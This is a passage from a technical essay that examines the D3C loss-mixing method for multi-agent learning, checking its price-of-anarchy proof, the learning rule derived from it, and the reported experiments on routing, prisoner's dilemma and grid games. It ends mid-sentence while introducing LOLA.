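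$$\frac{\lambda_i}{m_i} \geq \frac{c_i}{b_i} + \frac{a_i}{m_i b_i}.$$

The right side is smallest when $m_i$ is as large as possible, so the agent can set $m_i = \bar\mu$. The condition $\lambda_i \geq m_i$ only keeps the ratio from falling below 1. The solution is

$$\rho_i = \max\left(1,\; \frac{c_i}{b_i} + \frac{a_i}{\bar\mu\, b_i}\right).$$

All agents can use the same value of $m_i$, so the ratio for the group is the largest $\rho_i$.

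The logarithm comes from expanding $c_i/b_i$, the factor by which agent $i$'s loss grows during the step:

$$\frac{c_i}{b_i} = 1 + \Delta t\,\frac{\frac{d}{dt} f_i^A(x)}{f_i^A(x)} + O(\Delta t^2) = 1 + \Delta t\,\frac{d}{dt}\log f_i^A(x) + O(\Delta t^2).$$

Replacing $a_i$ with its main term, $\Delta t\,\|\nabla_{x_i} f_i^A(x)\|^2$, gives the theorem.

### Checking the proof

One problem is only a labeling error. The theorem calls $\bar\mu$ an upper limit on the smoothness parameter $\mu$, but the proof uses it as an upper limit on $1-\mu$. The proof needs $1-\mu$ to become large, and a very large upper limit on $\mu$ would have no effect because $\mu$ must be below 1.

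A more serious problem is that $(*)$ is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient, as Gemp and colleagues note. Some pairs of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it but not the full definition, which covers every pair of joint choices. The proof nevertheless minimizes $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ over all $\lambda$ and $\mu$ that satisfy $(*)$. The extra pairs can bring the minimum below the true smoothness bound, and it may then fail to be an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

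The gap can be closed because the full definition is more than this argument needs. Roughgarden observes that the standard proof uses the inequality only at equilibria, although the definition demands it for every outcome. On the short line, $(*)$ already compares the two joint choices that matter. Since no $a_i$ is negative, it implies

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i} \leq \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}.$$

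The left side is the total loss after the step divided by the total loss before it. We still need to show that this ratio is the local price of anarchy whenever the total loss grows.

On a short enough line, the slope of each agent's own loss hardly changes, whatever the others do. So an agent with a nonzero slope always prefers to go to the far end, and an agent with a zero slope cannot move. The only equilibrium is therefore $x'$, where the total loss is $\sum_i c_i$.

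Over a short distance the total is almost linear, so its lowest value on the line is at one of the two ends, up to an error of order $\Delta t^2$. If it is lowest at $x$, the local price of anarchy is $\sum_i c_i / \sum_i b_i$. If it is lowest at $x'$, the equilibrium is also the optimum and the ratio is 1.

With this established, the bound follows without smoothness. The growth of the total is a weighted average of the growth of the individual losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

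$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\cdot\frac{c_i}{b_i} \;\leq\; \max_i \frac{c_i}{b_i}.$$

Expanding $c_i/b_i$ as before gives the theorem without the fraction that contains $\bar\mu$. The fraction is never negative, so including it can only loosen the bound. The theorem is therefore correct, as is its stronger form with an unlimited $\bar\mu$, although the published proof has a gap.

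The elementary argument also shows that the bound can be loose. Suppose two agents have losses of 1 and 99, and a step changes them to 1.1 and 98. The total falls, so the local price of anarchy is 1, but the bound is about 1.1 because agent 1's loss has grown by 10%. Gemp and colleagues do not expect the bound to be tight in general and suggest that information about how the slopes change could improve it.

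The result also depends on using a single $\tau$ for all agents in the denominator's minimum. This excludes joint choices in which some agents take their step and others stay where they are. Suppose the losses are $f_1 = 1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ and $f_2 = 1 + x_2$, with both strategies at 0 and a step size of 0.01. When both agents take their step, each loss falls from 1 to 0.99, and the local price of anarchy is 1. If only agent 1 moved, the losses would be 0.96 and 1, for a total of 1.96 instead of 1.98. If the definition allowed this comparison, the ratio would be about 1.01, and the stronger form of the bound, which is 1 here, would be wrong.

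Finally, the theorem shows only that a short enough step exists. How short it must be depends on the slopes at the current point, and an agent whose own slope is nearly flat while the others' are steep may need a much smaller step. A fixed learning rate is therefore not guaranteed to be small enough throughout training.

### A game in which the bound is exact

Gemp and colleagues prove that the bound is exact in some games with an example simple enough to work through by hand. In one version, two agents have the losses

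$$f_1 = x_1 - 2x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = x_2 - 2x_1.$$

Each agent gains 1 by lowering its own number by 1, and this costs the other agent 2. Both numbers start at −1, so each agent has a loss of $-1 + 2 = 1$. Both slopes are 1, and a step of size 0.01 takes each number to −1.01. The possible losses at the ends of the line form a miniature prisoner's dilemma:

| | Agent 2 stays at −1 | Agent 2 moves to −1.01 |
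|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 stays at −1 | 1 and 1 | 1.02 and 0.99 |
| Agent 1 moves to −1.01 | 0.99 and 1.02 | 1.01 and 1.01 |

Moving saves an agent 0.01 whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to move. The total is then 2.02, compared with 2 if both stay, and the local price of anarchy is 1.01.

Each agent's own step lowers its loss at a rate of 1, and the other agent's step raises it at a rate of 2, so the loss grows at a net rate of 1. This is also the relative rate, because the loss itself is 1. With an unlimited $\bar\mu$, the bound is $1 + 0.01 \times 1 = 1.01$, which equals the true ratio. The two match because the losses are linear, which leaves no approximation error, and because both agents' losses grow by the same factor, so taking the maximum does not loosen the bound. With $\bar\mu = 1$, the bound would be 1.02.

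The ratio of 1.01 is close to 1 mainly because the step is short. If the agents could choose any number from −10 to −1, both would end up at −10 with a loss of 10 each, and the ordinary price of anarchy would be 10. The ratio approaches 1 in any such game as the step size goes to zero, so the growth rate in the bound is more informative.

The growth rate also responds to the mixing weights, which is what makes it useful for D3C. Suppose that each agent keeps a share $s$ of its loss and passes the rest to the other. Agent 1's mixed loss is then

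$$f_1^A = (3s-2)\,x_1 + (1-3s)\,x_2.$$

It still equals 1 at the starting point but now grows at rate $3s - 2$. The local price of anarchy falls from 1.01 when agents keep everything to 1.004 when they keep 80%, and it reaches 1 when they keep two thirds. If they keep less, both agents raise their numbers and both losses fall. The method from the previous section gives the same threshold but requires the payoffs for every combination of choices, while the local estimate needs only the slopes at the agents' current strategies.

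## The learning rule that follows from the estimate

Agents can lower the bound by adjusting their mixing weights while they learn. Gemp and colleagues turn this into a rule that each agent follows separately. An agent keeps its weights while its mixed loss is falling and changes them when the loss is rising.

### One term for each agent

The bound equals the growth of whichever agent's mixed loss is growing fastest. To minimize it directly, the agents would have to find out who that is and coordinate their response. Gemp and colleagues avoid this by replacing the maximum with a sum. If $z_i$ is agent $i$'s ReLU expression from the bound, then

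$$\rho_x(f^A, \Delta t) \;\leq\; 1 + \Delta t \max_i z_i \;\leq\; 1 + \Delta t \sum_i z_i.$$

No $z_i$ is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the maximum and is still an upper bound, though a looser one. If two agents' terms are 0.1 and 0.2, the maximum is 0.2 and the sum is 0.3.

Each agent then takes one term and tries to reduce it by changing only its own row of the mixing matrix:

$$\min_{A_i}\; 1 + \Delta t\, z_i + \nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_i \,\|\, A_i).$$

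The last part is a penalty that pulls the weights back towards self-interest. The row $e_i$ represents an agent that keeps its whole loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. Here it reduces to $-\log A_{ii}$, which is zero for an agent that keeps its whole loss and 0.69 for one that keeps half, and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. Gemp and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\nu$, to zero in most of their experiments and to at most 0.00001 in the others, so the penalty had almost no influence on their results. The agents stay tied to their original interests mainly because each starts out keeping 99% of its own loss.

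Gemp and colleagues write that the problem "factorizes" into these separate tasks, but this is only an approximation. Agent $i$'s row also affects what the other agents learn from, and therefore their terms in the sum. In the earlier game with losses $x_1 - 2x_2$ and $x_2 - 2x_1$, suppose both agents keep 99%. If agent 1 keeps 98% instead, its own mixed loss grows about 0.039 more slowly, but agent 2's grows about 0.009 faster. Agent 1 ignores the effect on agent 2, so it chooses its weights selfishly, much as the commuters on Pigou's roads choose their routes. The ignored effect is small here, but it is not guaranteed to be small in other games.

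### Dropping the logarithm

The term $z_i$ contains the growth of the *logarithm* of a loss, which exists only if the loss is positive. Many games have rewards as well as penalties, so Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm and use the growth of the loss itself. They also replace the fraction containing $\bar\mu$ with a constant $\epsilon$ that the user chooses. The update becomes

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i - \eta_A \nabla_{A_i}\left[\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{d}{dt} f_i^A(x) + \epsilon\right) - \nu \log A_{ii}\right],$$

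where $\eta_A$ is the learning rate for the weights. In practice an agent changes the logarithms of its weights and then rescales the weights, which keeps them positive and makes them sum to 1. It updates its strategy $x_i$ at the same time, by ordinary gradient descent on its mixed loss.

The logarithm comes from defining the price of anarchy as a ratio. Gemp and colleagues suggest that defining it as a difference would avoid the logarithm, but they do not work out such a definition. They defend the change by noting that the ratio is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on constants added to the losses.

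Without the logarithm, the size of the update depends on the units of the loss, because doubling every loss doubles the growth rates instead of leaving them unchanged.

The logarithm also changes what counts as an improvement. In the two-agent game, each mixed loss grows at the rate $3s - 2$ found earlier, which is 0.97 at the starting share $s = 0.99$. The slope of agent 1's growth in its own share is $6s - 2$, or 3.94, so agent 1 should keep less of its loss. Of this slope, 2.97 comes from a change in behavior, because agent 2 learns to do agent 1 less harm once it bears part of agent 1's loss. The other 0.97 comes only from agent 1 carrying less of a growing loss. If both losses are 1, the logarithm cancels this second part. Without the logarithm, an agent has some reason to pass on a growing loss even if nobody behaves better as a result.

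In this game, both versions change the shares in the same direction. With $\epsilon = 0$ and small steps, the two agents lower their shares until they keep about two thirds. At that point, their losses stop growing and the weights stop changing.

Gemp and colleagues chose two other parts of the rule by trial and error. They found that having each agent try to slow the growth of its original loss, instead of its mixed one, worked in a two-player prisoner's dilemma but failed with three, five and ten players. They also tried letting agents choose whose losses to take on, instead of who receives their own. That should work in theory, but it made little progress in the prisoner's dilemma.

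### The resemblance to win-stay, lose-shift

The update has the same form as win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that keeps the present behavior after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analyzed the rule for one person with two coins. The person earns a dollar for every head but does not know how often either coin lands heads, and so tosses the same coin again after a head and switches after a tail. The rule falls furthest short of the better coin when one coin never lands heads and the other does so 58.6% of the time. It then earns about 41 cents a toss in the long run, 17 cents less than the better coin alone. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can fall short by an average of 50 cents a toss. The problem has no second player, so the rule began as a way to deal with unknown odds rather than conflicts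 of interest.

It became famous as a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated the evolution of many strategies and found that this one, which they call Pavlov, did unexpectedly well. With the rewards used earlier (4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone), Pavlov repeats its move after a reward of 3 or 4 and changes it after 0 or 1.

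Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The defector gets 4 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. Under tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move, the same mistake makes the players retaliate in turn forever. Pavlov also exploits players who always cooperate, because it keeps defecting once an accidental defection has paid off. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and then attracting defectors.

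Gemp and colleagues call their rule "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift". Pavlov compares each result with a fixed standard, whereas D3C responds to whether results are improving or worsening. A driver therefore keeps the same weights when mixed travel time falls from 80 minutes to 78, which is still a poor result, but changes them when it rises from 65 minutes to 66, which is nearly optimal. D3C is more like the "Yesterday strategy" described in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of evolutionary game theory. That strategy repeats an action only if the payoff was at least as good as in the round before.

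The rules also differ in what the agent changes. Pavlov switches between cooperation and defection, whereas a D3C agent adjusts how it divides its loss. The D3C agent's actions change only indirectly, as it and the other agents learn from the new loss mixtures.

Gemp and colleagues conclude from these results that win-stay, lose-shift can be derived from minimizing the price of anarchy. The derivation explains the general pattern. The price of anarchy is never below 1, so the bound stops at 1 and is flat wherever an agent's loss is falling fast enough, which gives the agent no reason to change its weights. Where the loss is rising, the slope of the bound shows which change in the weights would slow the rise.

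But this rule is about trends and weights, and deriving it from the price of anarchy requires several approximations. The derivation is restricted to one short step, replaces the maximum with a sum, and leaves out other agents' terms and the logarithm. It does not prove that agents who follow the rule will lower the price of anarchy of the whole game. Pavlov's success in simulated evolution is not evidence for this either, since those players chose between two actions and had no weights to adjust.

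### The algorithm for reinforcement learning

To compute the update exactly, an agent must know how its weights affect everyone's learning, which means differentiating through the other agents' losses. That is feasible for four drivers with known travel times. In reinforcement learning the agents have no such formulas, so Gemp and colleagues have each agent find out by experiment whether a change in its weights helps. Agent $i$ repeats four steps:

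1. **Perturb the weights.** The agent draws a random direction $\tilde a_i$, a list of $n$ numbers whose squares sum to 1. It adds a small multiple $\delta\,\tilde a_i$ to the logarithms of its weights and rescales the result to get trial weights $\tilde A_i$.
2. **Hold them.** It keeps the trial weights for a random number of episodes $\tau$, between 5 and 10 in the larger games. Meanwhile, it trains its policy as usual on the mixed reward $\tilde r_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ji} r_j$.
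3. **Compare returns.** It computes its average mixed return $G$ over the trial and compares it with the average $G_b$ from the previous trial: $\tilde\rho_i = \text{ReLU}\big((G_b - G)/\tau + \epsilon\big)$.
4. **Update.** It goes back to the weights it had before the trial and subtracts $\eta_A \tilde\rho_i \tilde a_i$ from their logarithms. The weights therefore move in the direction opposite to the perturbation, and they move further the more the return fell. Then a new trial begins.

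This example uses invented numbers, with $\delta$ and $\eta_A$ both set to 0.5 to make the changes easy to see. Two agents each keep 90% of their reward. Both happen to draw a trial of five episodes, $\epsilon$ is zero, and there is no penalty.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept before the trial | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random direction (own weight, other's weight) | 0.6, −0.8 | −0.6, 0.8 |
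| Share kept during the trial | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Average return before mixing | 20 | 10 |
| Average mixed return | 20.8 | 9.2 |
| Average mixed return in the previous trial | 24.8 | 8.2 |
| $\tilde\rho_i$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share kept after the update | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Agent 1 keeps 95% of its 20 and receives 18% of agent 2's 10, which makes 20.8. That is 4 less than in the previous trial, or 0.8 per episode. Because agent 1 had tried keeping more and its return fell, it now keeps less than it did at the start. Agent 2 had tried giving more away, and its mixed return rose. It still goes back to keeping 90%, because "staying" means keeping the old weights, not the ones it just tried, so with $\epsilon = 0$ an agent changes its weights only when its mixed return falls.

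One trial is weak evidence, since agent 1's return may have fallen because agent 2 was also experimenting, because both policies were changing, or by chance. The method relies on these influences averaging out over many trials, so that the directions that actually cause harm have a lasting effect on the weights.

The comparison with win-stay, lose-shift is less exact in the larger games, Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch, where Gemp and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 100. With that setting, $\tilde\rho_i$ is zero only if the average mixed return rises by at least 500 from one trial to the next. Since a coin or an apple is worth 1, the weights move after almost every trial, including good ones. They move less after a good trial than after a bad one, so the agents can learn from both, but the weights also move randomly far more. At the learning rate of 0.001 used in these games, $\epsilon$ alone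 shifts the logarithms by 0.1 per trial, which is as large as the perturbation.

### What the agents have to share

During training, each agent broadcasts its reward, one number per time step. It also needs to know its share of each other agent's reward, unless the others send it amounts already weighted by that share. No agent has to reveal its learning rule or its policy, which may be a neural network with many parameters. Gemp and colleagues suggest that very large groups could reduce communication by having each agent share with only a few others at a time, but they did not test this.

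D3C still needs the agents' rewards, which may be too much to ask where rewards are private. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to one another. In their method, an agent learns to predict its own reward, then applies the prediction to what it sees another agent do to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. In two of three games, the best such agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. In the third, Commons Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards earned a higher total. The method still needed agents to have one another's observations and actions during training, and in the main experiments all of them were rewarded for the same things. D3C does not depend on either condition.

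### Other ways for agents to change one another's rewards

The simplest alternative is gifting, which gives each agent an extra action that transfers some reward to another. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that if the gift is deducted from the giver's reward, a one-shot game keeps the same pure-strategy equilibria, and agents give nothing at any of them. Gifting therefore cannot remove the bad equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as mixing rewards can, but it can steer learners towards the better of two existing equilibria.

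In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues have each agent train a neural network that decides how much to reward the others. The agent adjusts this network by working out how its rewards will change the others' learning and thus its own return, so it must know or model their policies. The rewards are not budget balanced because they do not come out of the giver's own reward, although a cost term discourages large ones. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that these agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs but did much worse when the payoffs were rescaled. D3C's weights are shares, so the amounts transferred scale with the rewards. Without the logarithm, however, how fast the weights change still depends on the scale of the rewards.

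OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2, mixed rewards in the same way as D3C but with a single weight set by hand. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) call this weight "team spirit". They raised it during training from 0.3, where each of the five players keeps 76% of its own reward, to 1, where all five split everything equally. A low team spirit made it easier for each player to identify the effects of its own actions while it was still learning the basics. The purpose was not to resolve a conflict of interest, since the players were on the same side from the start.

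## What the experiments found

D3C brought agents close to the best group outcome in small games whose losses follow known formulas. In larger games, where agents had to learn from experience, total reward also rose, but more slowly and less steadily, and it is less clear that the learning rule caused the increase. Gemp and colleagues ran all of these tests between 2020 and 2022.

The experiments mostly compared D3C with two extremes, agents that learn only from their own losses and fully cooperative agents that all learn from the group's average loss. The main measure is the total loss D3C agents end up with, divided by the total for fully cooperative agents. The first version of the paper calls this the price of anarchy, and the published version calls it the "ratio to optimal". The second name is more accurate, because a ratio of 1 shows only that these learners did well, not that every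 equilibrium is good.

### The four drivers and 1,000 other networks

In the four-driver network, each driver learned a probability for each route, starting from random values. Gemp and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times. Without the shortcut, ordinary gradient descent and D3C both brought the ratio close to 1, as expected when there is no dilemma to solve. With the shortcut open, gradient descent ended at the 80-minute equilibrium, while D3C brought the average ratio close to 1.

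The researchers then generated 1,000 other networks of the same shape. Each congested road took 1 to 20 minutes per driver on it. Each fixed road took 10 to 20 minutes longer than the congested road it competed with, even when all four drivers used the congested one. They set the shortcut's travel time so that taking it was always faster for each driver, although all four together would do better without it. On average, D3C drivers had shorter trips than drivers using gradient descent.

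All of these networks therefore exhibited Braess's paradox. The test shows that the first result did not depend on one favorable set of travel times. The only evidence of how D3C behaves where selfish drivers already do well comes from the single network without a shortcut.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its ratio

For the prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues replaced the usual table of payoffs with smooth losses. With two players, these are

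$$f_1 = x_1^2 + (x_2 - c)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = x_2^2 + (x_1 - c)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is how much player $i$ cooperates and $c$ is a positive constant. Each player wants to set its own number to 0, which is defection, and wants the other player's number to be $c$.

With $n$ players, each player chooses a separate number for each of the others. Suppose that $x$ is how much one player cooperates with another. It adds $(x-c)^2$ to the recipient's loss and $x^2$ to the loss of each of the other $n-1$ players, including the one who chooses it. Its contribution to the total is therefore

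$$(n-1)x^2 + (x-c)^2.$$

At the only equilibrium, $x = 0$ and the contribution is $c^2$. The contribution is smallest at $x = c/n$, where it is $(n-1)c^2/n$. There are $n(n-1)$ such numbers, all with the same contribution, so the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{c^2}{(n-1)c^2/n} = \frac{n}{n-1}.$$

The paper gives the ratio as $n/(c(n-1))$ and concludes that it grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The error comes from the equilibrium total, which Gemp and colleagues write as $n(n-1)c$ when it should be $n(n-1)c^2$. Both correct totals scale with $c^2$, so changing $c$ only changes the units and leaves the ratio the same.

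The main experiment is unaffected, because it has ten players and $c = 1$, for which both formulas give $10/9$. But an experiment in the appendix has ten players and $c = 1/9$, and its caption gives a ratio of 10. The true ratio is again $10/9$, so the apparent tenfold improvement is a 10% reduction in total loss. The hardest version tested has two players and a ratio of 2. Adding players makes this dilemma milder, because everyone except the recipient would rather a player defected.

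In each version, D3C reached the optimum from 1,000 random starting points with hardly any variation between runs, whereas ordinary gradient descent provably ends at the equilibrium. If every player keeps a share $s$ of its loss and divides the rest equally among the others, each chooses $x = c(1-s)/(n-1)$. This equals the optimal $c/n$ only when $s = 1/n$, so the players had to learn to share all losses equally. They learned to do so in the two-player run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail.

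The two variants of the rule that Gemp and colleagues dropped also failed in this game. The variant based on agents' original losses worked only with two players. It failed in the groups of three, five and ten, where selfishness did less damage (the corrected ratios are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.11). In the other variant, an agent that takes on a loss is worse off at once and benefits only if its own behaviour then improves. In the version that worked, an agent that passes on a loss gets immediate relief, which may be partly why it learned to share.

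### Two prey and a predator

In Trust-Your-Brother, a programmed predator chases two agents around a ring of six cells for five steps. It moves toward the nearer agent and stops when next to it. An agent loses 0.01 whenever it tries to move and 1 whenever the predator is next to it. The threatened agent can escape only if the other moves out of its way. The pair loses about 5 per episode if the other agent stays still, compared with 0.1 if both keep moving.

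The agents learned with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. Each of the two agents was closer to the predator in half of the training episodes. Over 1,000 runs, agents using D3C came close to the highest possible total, and both gave more weight to the other's reward as they learned.

This is a fairly easy test of reward sharing. Moving lowers the unthreatened agent's reward by 0.01 and spares the other agent a loss of about 1, so an agent has a reason to move once it bears about 1% of the other's losses. The agents' starting weights, 99% and 1%, are at that threshold.

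### Coins

Coins is harder because the agents use neural networks and have to learn to find their way around. Two agents move on a five-by-five grid for 500 steps. Each coin belongs to one of them, but either can pick it up for a reward of 1. When an agent takes the other's coin, the other loses 2.

The agents learned with A2C, a standard method in which an agent uses an estimate of its expected return to help judge its actions. Gemp and colleagues chose D3C's settings using five separate validation runs, then carried out ten training runs. The total reward approached that of fully cooperative agents.

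The cooperation was not stable. In one run, which began with each agent keeping 90% of its reward, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, went back to taking them for a while, and then cooperated again. During the lapse, both had shifted weight back towards their own rewards. Similar swings occurred with other settings.

Gemp and colleagues suggest that the agents were reciprocating, because their attention to their own rewards tended to rise and fall together. The changes had correlations of 0.19 to 0.34, and a comparison with resampled pairs gave a p-value of 0.018. However, attention appears to be the ratio of the share an agent keeps to the share it receives from the other. If agent 2 becomes more selfish, both agents' ratios rise, because agent 2 keeps more and passes less to agent 1. With both agents keeping about 90%, independent changes of equal size would produce a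 correlation of about 0.22, so the agents may not have been responding to each other.

### Cleanup and HarvestPatch

Cleanup is a five-agent version of the river-cleaning game described earlier. Over ten runs, D3C agents earned more than agents using A2C alone, both in total and individually. Fully cooperative agents always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned the river and earned nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all five earned a positive reward.

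Mohamed and colleagues later found a similar split with a different learning algorithm. In their most productive group, each of the five agents gave a fixed weight to the others' rewards. The group collected 1,530 apples per episode, but two agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The division of labour in the cooperative baseline is therefore not specific to one program.

Willis and colleagues note in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) that D3C did not reach the total reward of optimal cooperation in games of this kind. They suggest that D3C gives up some group reward to limit transfers between agents. This trade-off is unlikely to be the main cause, because the penalty on transfers was zero or almost zero in these experiments.

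The weakest positive result is from HarvestPatch, a game similar to Commons Harvest. D3C earned more than A2C, but Gemp and colleagues say the improvement was slow.

Gemp and colleagues also tried a simplified Cleanup with fast-growing apples and agents that always face the same way. Yang and colleagues had used it to test their method, in which agents learn to reward one another, and reported that ordinary actor-critic learners failed to reach the best total. Gemp and colleagues found the opposite with A2C, and D3C also came close to the best total. They did not run Yang and colleagues' method because it did not fit their decentralized program, but its published results also approach the maximum. If selfish learners can solve this version too, it cannot be used to tell which way of changing incentives is better.

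### Whether agents could ever keep their weights

With $\epsilon$ at 100, agents in Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch would keep their old weights only if their average mixed return rose by at least 500 from one trial to the next, or by 1,000 for the longest trials.

Such a rise was impossible in Coins. The algorithm uses discounted returns, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $0.98^t$ of its value, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to no more than 50. An agent's mixed reward in Coins is always between −2 and 2 per step, so its return stays between −100 and 100 and can rise by at most 200. In Cleanup, five agents that each ate an apple at every step would have a combined return of 250. The same limit applies to HarvestPatch for any group of fewer than ten agents, if apples are the only source of reward.

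Even without discounting, the agents would almost never have kept their weights. In Coins, a rise of 500 would require an extra unit of reward at every step of the episode. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of the river-cleaning game, the most productive group averaged about 306 apples per agent, so even a rise from zero to that level in one trial would be too small.

The "keep my weights" half of the rule therefore never applied in any of the three games. The agents could still learn from the size of each update, but these results are not evidence for win-stay, lose-shift. In Trust-Your-Brother, $\epsilon$ was 0, so agents could keep their weights.

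The large constant also makes the results harder to interpret. For example, the update has a size of 0.102 if an agent's average return falls by 10 over a five-episode trial, and 0.098 if it rises by 10. The agent learns from this small difference, while the remaining 0.1 is a step in a random direction.

These random steps can add up. For two agents, they typically change the logarithm of the ratio between an agent's two weights by 0.1 per trial. That ratio starts at 99 to 1, so its logarithm has to change by 4.6 to reach an equal split. The typical distance covered grows with the square root of the number of steps, so chance alone could take an agent that far in about 2,100 trials, or 16,000 episodes.

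Agents begin almost entirely selfish. The logarithm of the weight each agent gives the other starts at −4.6, and the algorithm does not let it fall below −5, so the weight has much more room to drift towards sharing than away from it. Some of the cooperation in Coins, and some of the swings, could come from this drift. Using a control group whose weights moved at random by the same amounts, or repeating the experiments with $\epsilon = 0$, would help to show whether they do.

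### The missing comparison with a fixed share

Fully cooperative agents are a special case of fixed sharing in which each of $n$ agents keeps $1/n$ of its reward. They were the best baseline in these experiments, and D3C at best came close to their total reward. If only total reward matters, the results give no reason to learn the weights instead of splitting all rewards equally from the start.

D3C could still be useful if agents want to give away less, or do not know in advance how much sharing their game requires. Testing this would require comparing D3C with fixed shares between the two extremes. The table shows how much agents could keep and still have a reason to do what is best for the group, assuming they all keep the same share and divide the rest equally.

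| Game | Largest share each agent can keep |
|---|---|
| Trust-Your-Brother | about 99% |
| Coins | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two players | 50% |
| Four-driver network | 31% |
| Clean Up, seven agents | at least 25%, below 29% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten players | 10% |

The figure for Coins follows from the rewards. When an agent takes the other's coin, it gains 1 and the other loses 2, so an agent that keeps less than two thirds of its reward ends up worse off by taking the coin. Willis and colleagues estimated the range for Clean Up from experiments on a different version of the game. Their agents did slightly better at the estimated level than when they split everything equally, so a well-chosen fixed share might beat both extremes that Gemp and colleagues tested.

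Because these shares differ so much, a method that found a suitable one in each game without being told would have a real advantage. However, the experiments do not compare how much D3C agents kept with how much they could have kept.

A later experiment with Coins includes the kind of baseline that the D3C experiments lack. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a separate learner, called the principal, that pays the agents for behaviour that raises the total reward. The comparison group receives a constant proportion of the total, set to match what the principal ended up paying. Agents are selfish when this proportion is 0 and fully cooperative when it is 1. An equivalent test of D3C would train new agents with the weights fixed at their final or average values. If these agents did as well as the original ones, adjusting the weights during training would matter only as a way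 to find those values.

A mixing matrix can also let agents form teams, which a uniform share cannot do because it treats all other agents alike. Gemp and colleagues simulated an election between two parties with two candidates each, where candidates who attack a party colleague hurt their party's chances. After 1,000 steps, each candidate gave about 46% weight to itself, 46% to its colleague and 4% to each opponent, so the candidates had formed teams but still competed with the other party. The simulation was small and used known losses, and Gemp and colleagues did not compare the result with a fixed matrix that put the candidates in teams from the start.

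Later studies of fixed sharing have not filled these gaps, because neither Willis and colleagues nor Mohamed and colleagues ran D3C alongside it.

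## Whether a low local estimate means high welfare

D3C agents reduce the local price of anarchy, but the group's welfare depends on the global one. The local ratio compares only joint strategies along a single learning step, so it can equal 1 even at the worst outcome in the game, as one of Gemp and colleagues' examples shows.

### The estimate on the way to a bad equilibrium

The example is the effort game used earlier to illustrate the local ratio, in which the losses are

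$$f_1 = x_1^2 + \frac{1}{x_2^2 + k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2 = x_2^2 + \frac{1}{x_1^2 + k},$$

with $k = 0.1$. Each agent loses 10 at the equilibrium, where neither makes any effort, and 1.9 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 5.26. (Gemp and colleagues give it as $1/k$, which would be 10, but the losses they list imply $1/(k(2-k))$.) No other joint choice has a higher total loss than this equilibrium.

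Agents that learn only from their own losses reach zero effort from any starting point. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, so each step of size 0.01 cuts an agent's effort by 2%. The table shows two such agents moving from the optimum to zero effort. The local estimate is the bound from the earlier theorem with an unlimited $\bar\mu$.

| Effort of both agents | Loss of each | Total relative to optimum | Local estimate |
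|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 1.91 | 1.00 | 1.004 |
| 0.7 | 2.18 | 1.15 | 1.017 |
| 0.5 | 3.11 | 1.64 | 1.023 |
| 0.3 | 5.35 | 2.82 | 1.018 |
| 0.1 | 9.10 | 4.79 | 1.004 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 5.26 | 1 |

The estimate is about the same at an effort of 0.1 as at 0.9, although the total loss is almost five times as high at 0.1. This is because the estimate measures how fast the losses are growing, and they grow fastest in the middle of the decline.

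At zero effort, every slope is zero and the agents stop moving. The short line that defines the local ratio shrinks to a single point, so the total loss at that point is both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio is exactly 1. An agent watching the estimate would therefore get a warning only during the decline.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, describe a similar problem with equilibria where every agent randomizes over all its actions. These remain equilibria if every loss is negated, so you can't tell from them whether the agents are trying to lower or raise their losses. They also argue that learners rarely reach the worst equilibria of many well-known games. In the effort game, however, selfish learners always do.

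### Why predicting the other agent does not help

Some learning methods try to avoid bad equilibria by predicting how the other agents will learn. One is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Instead of minimizing its loss against agent 2's present strategy, agent 1 minimizes the loss it expects after agent 2's next learning step:

$$f_1\!\left(x_1,\; x_2 - \alpha \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_2}\right),$$

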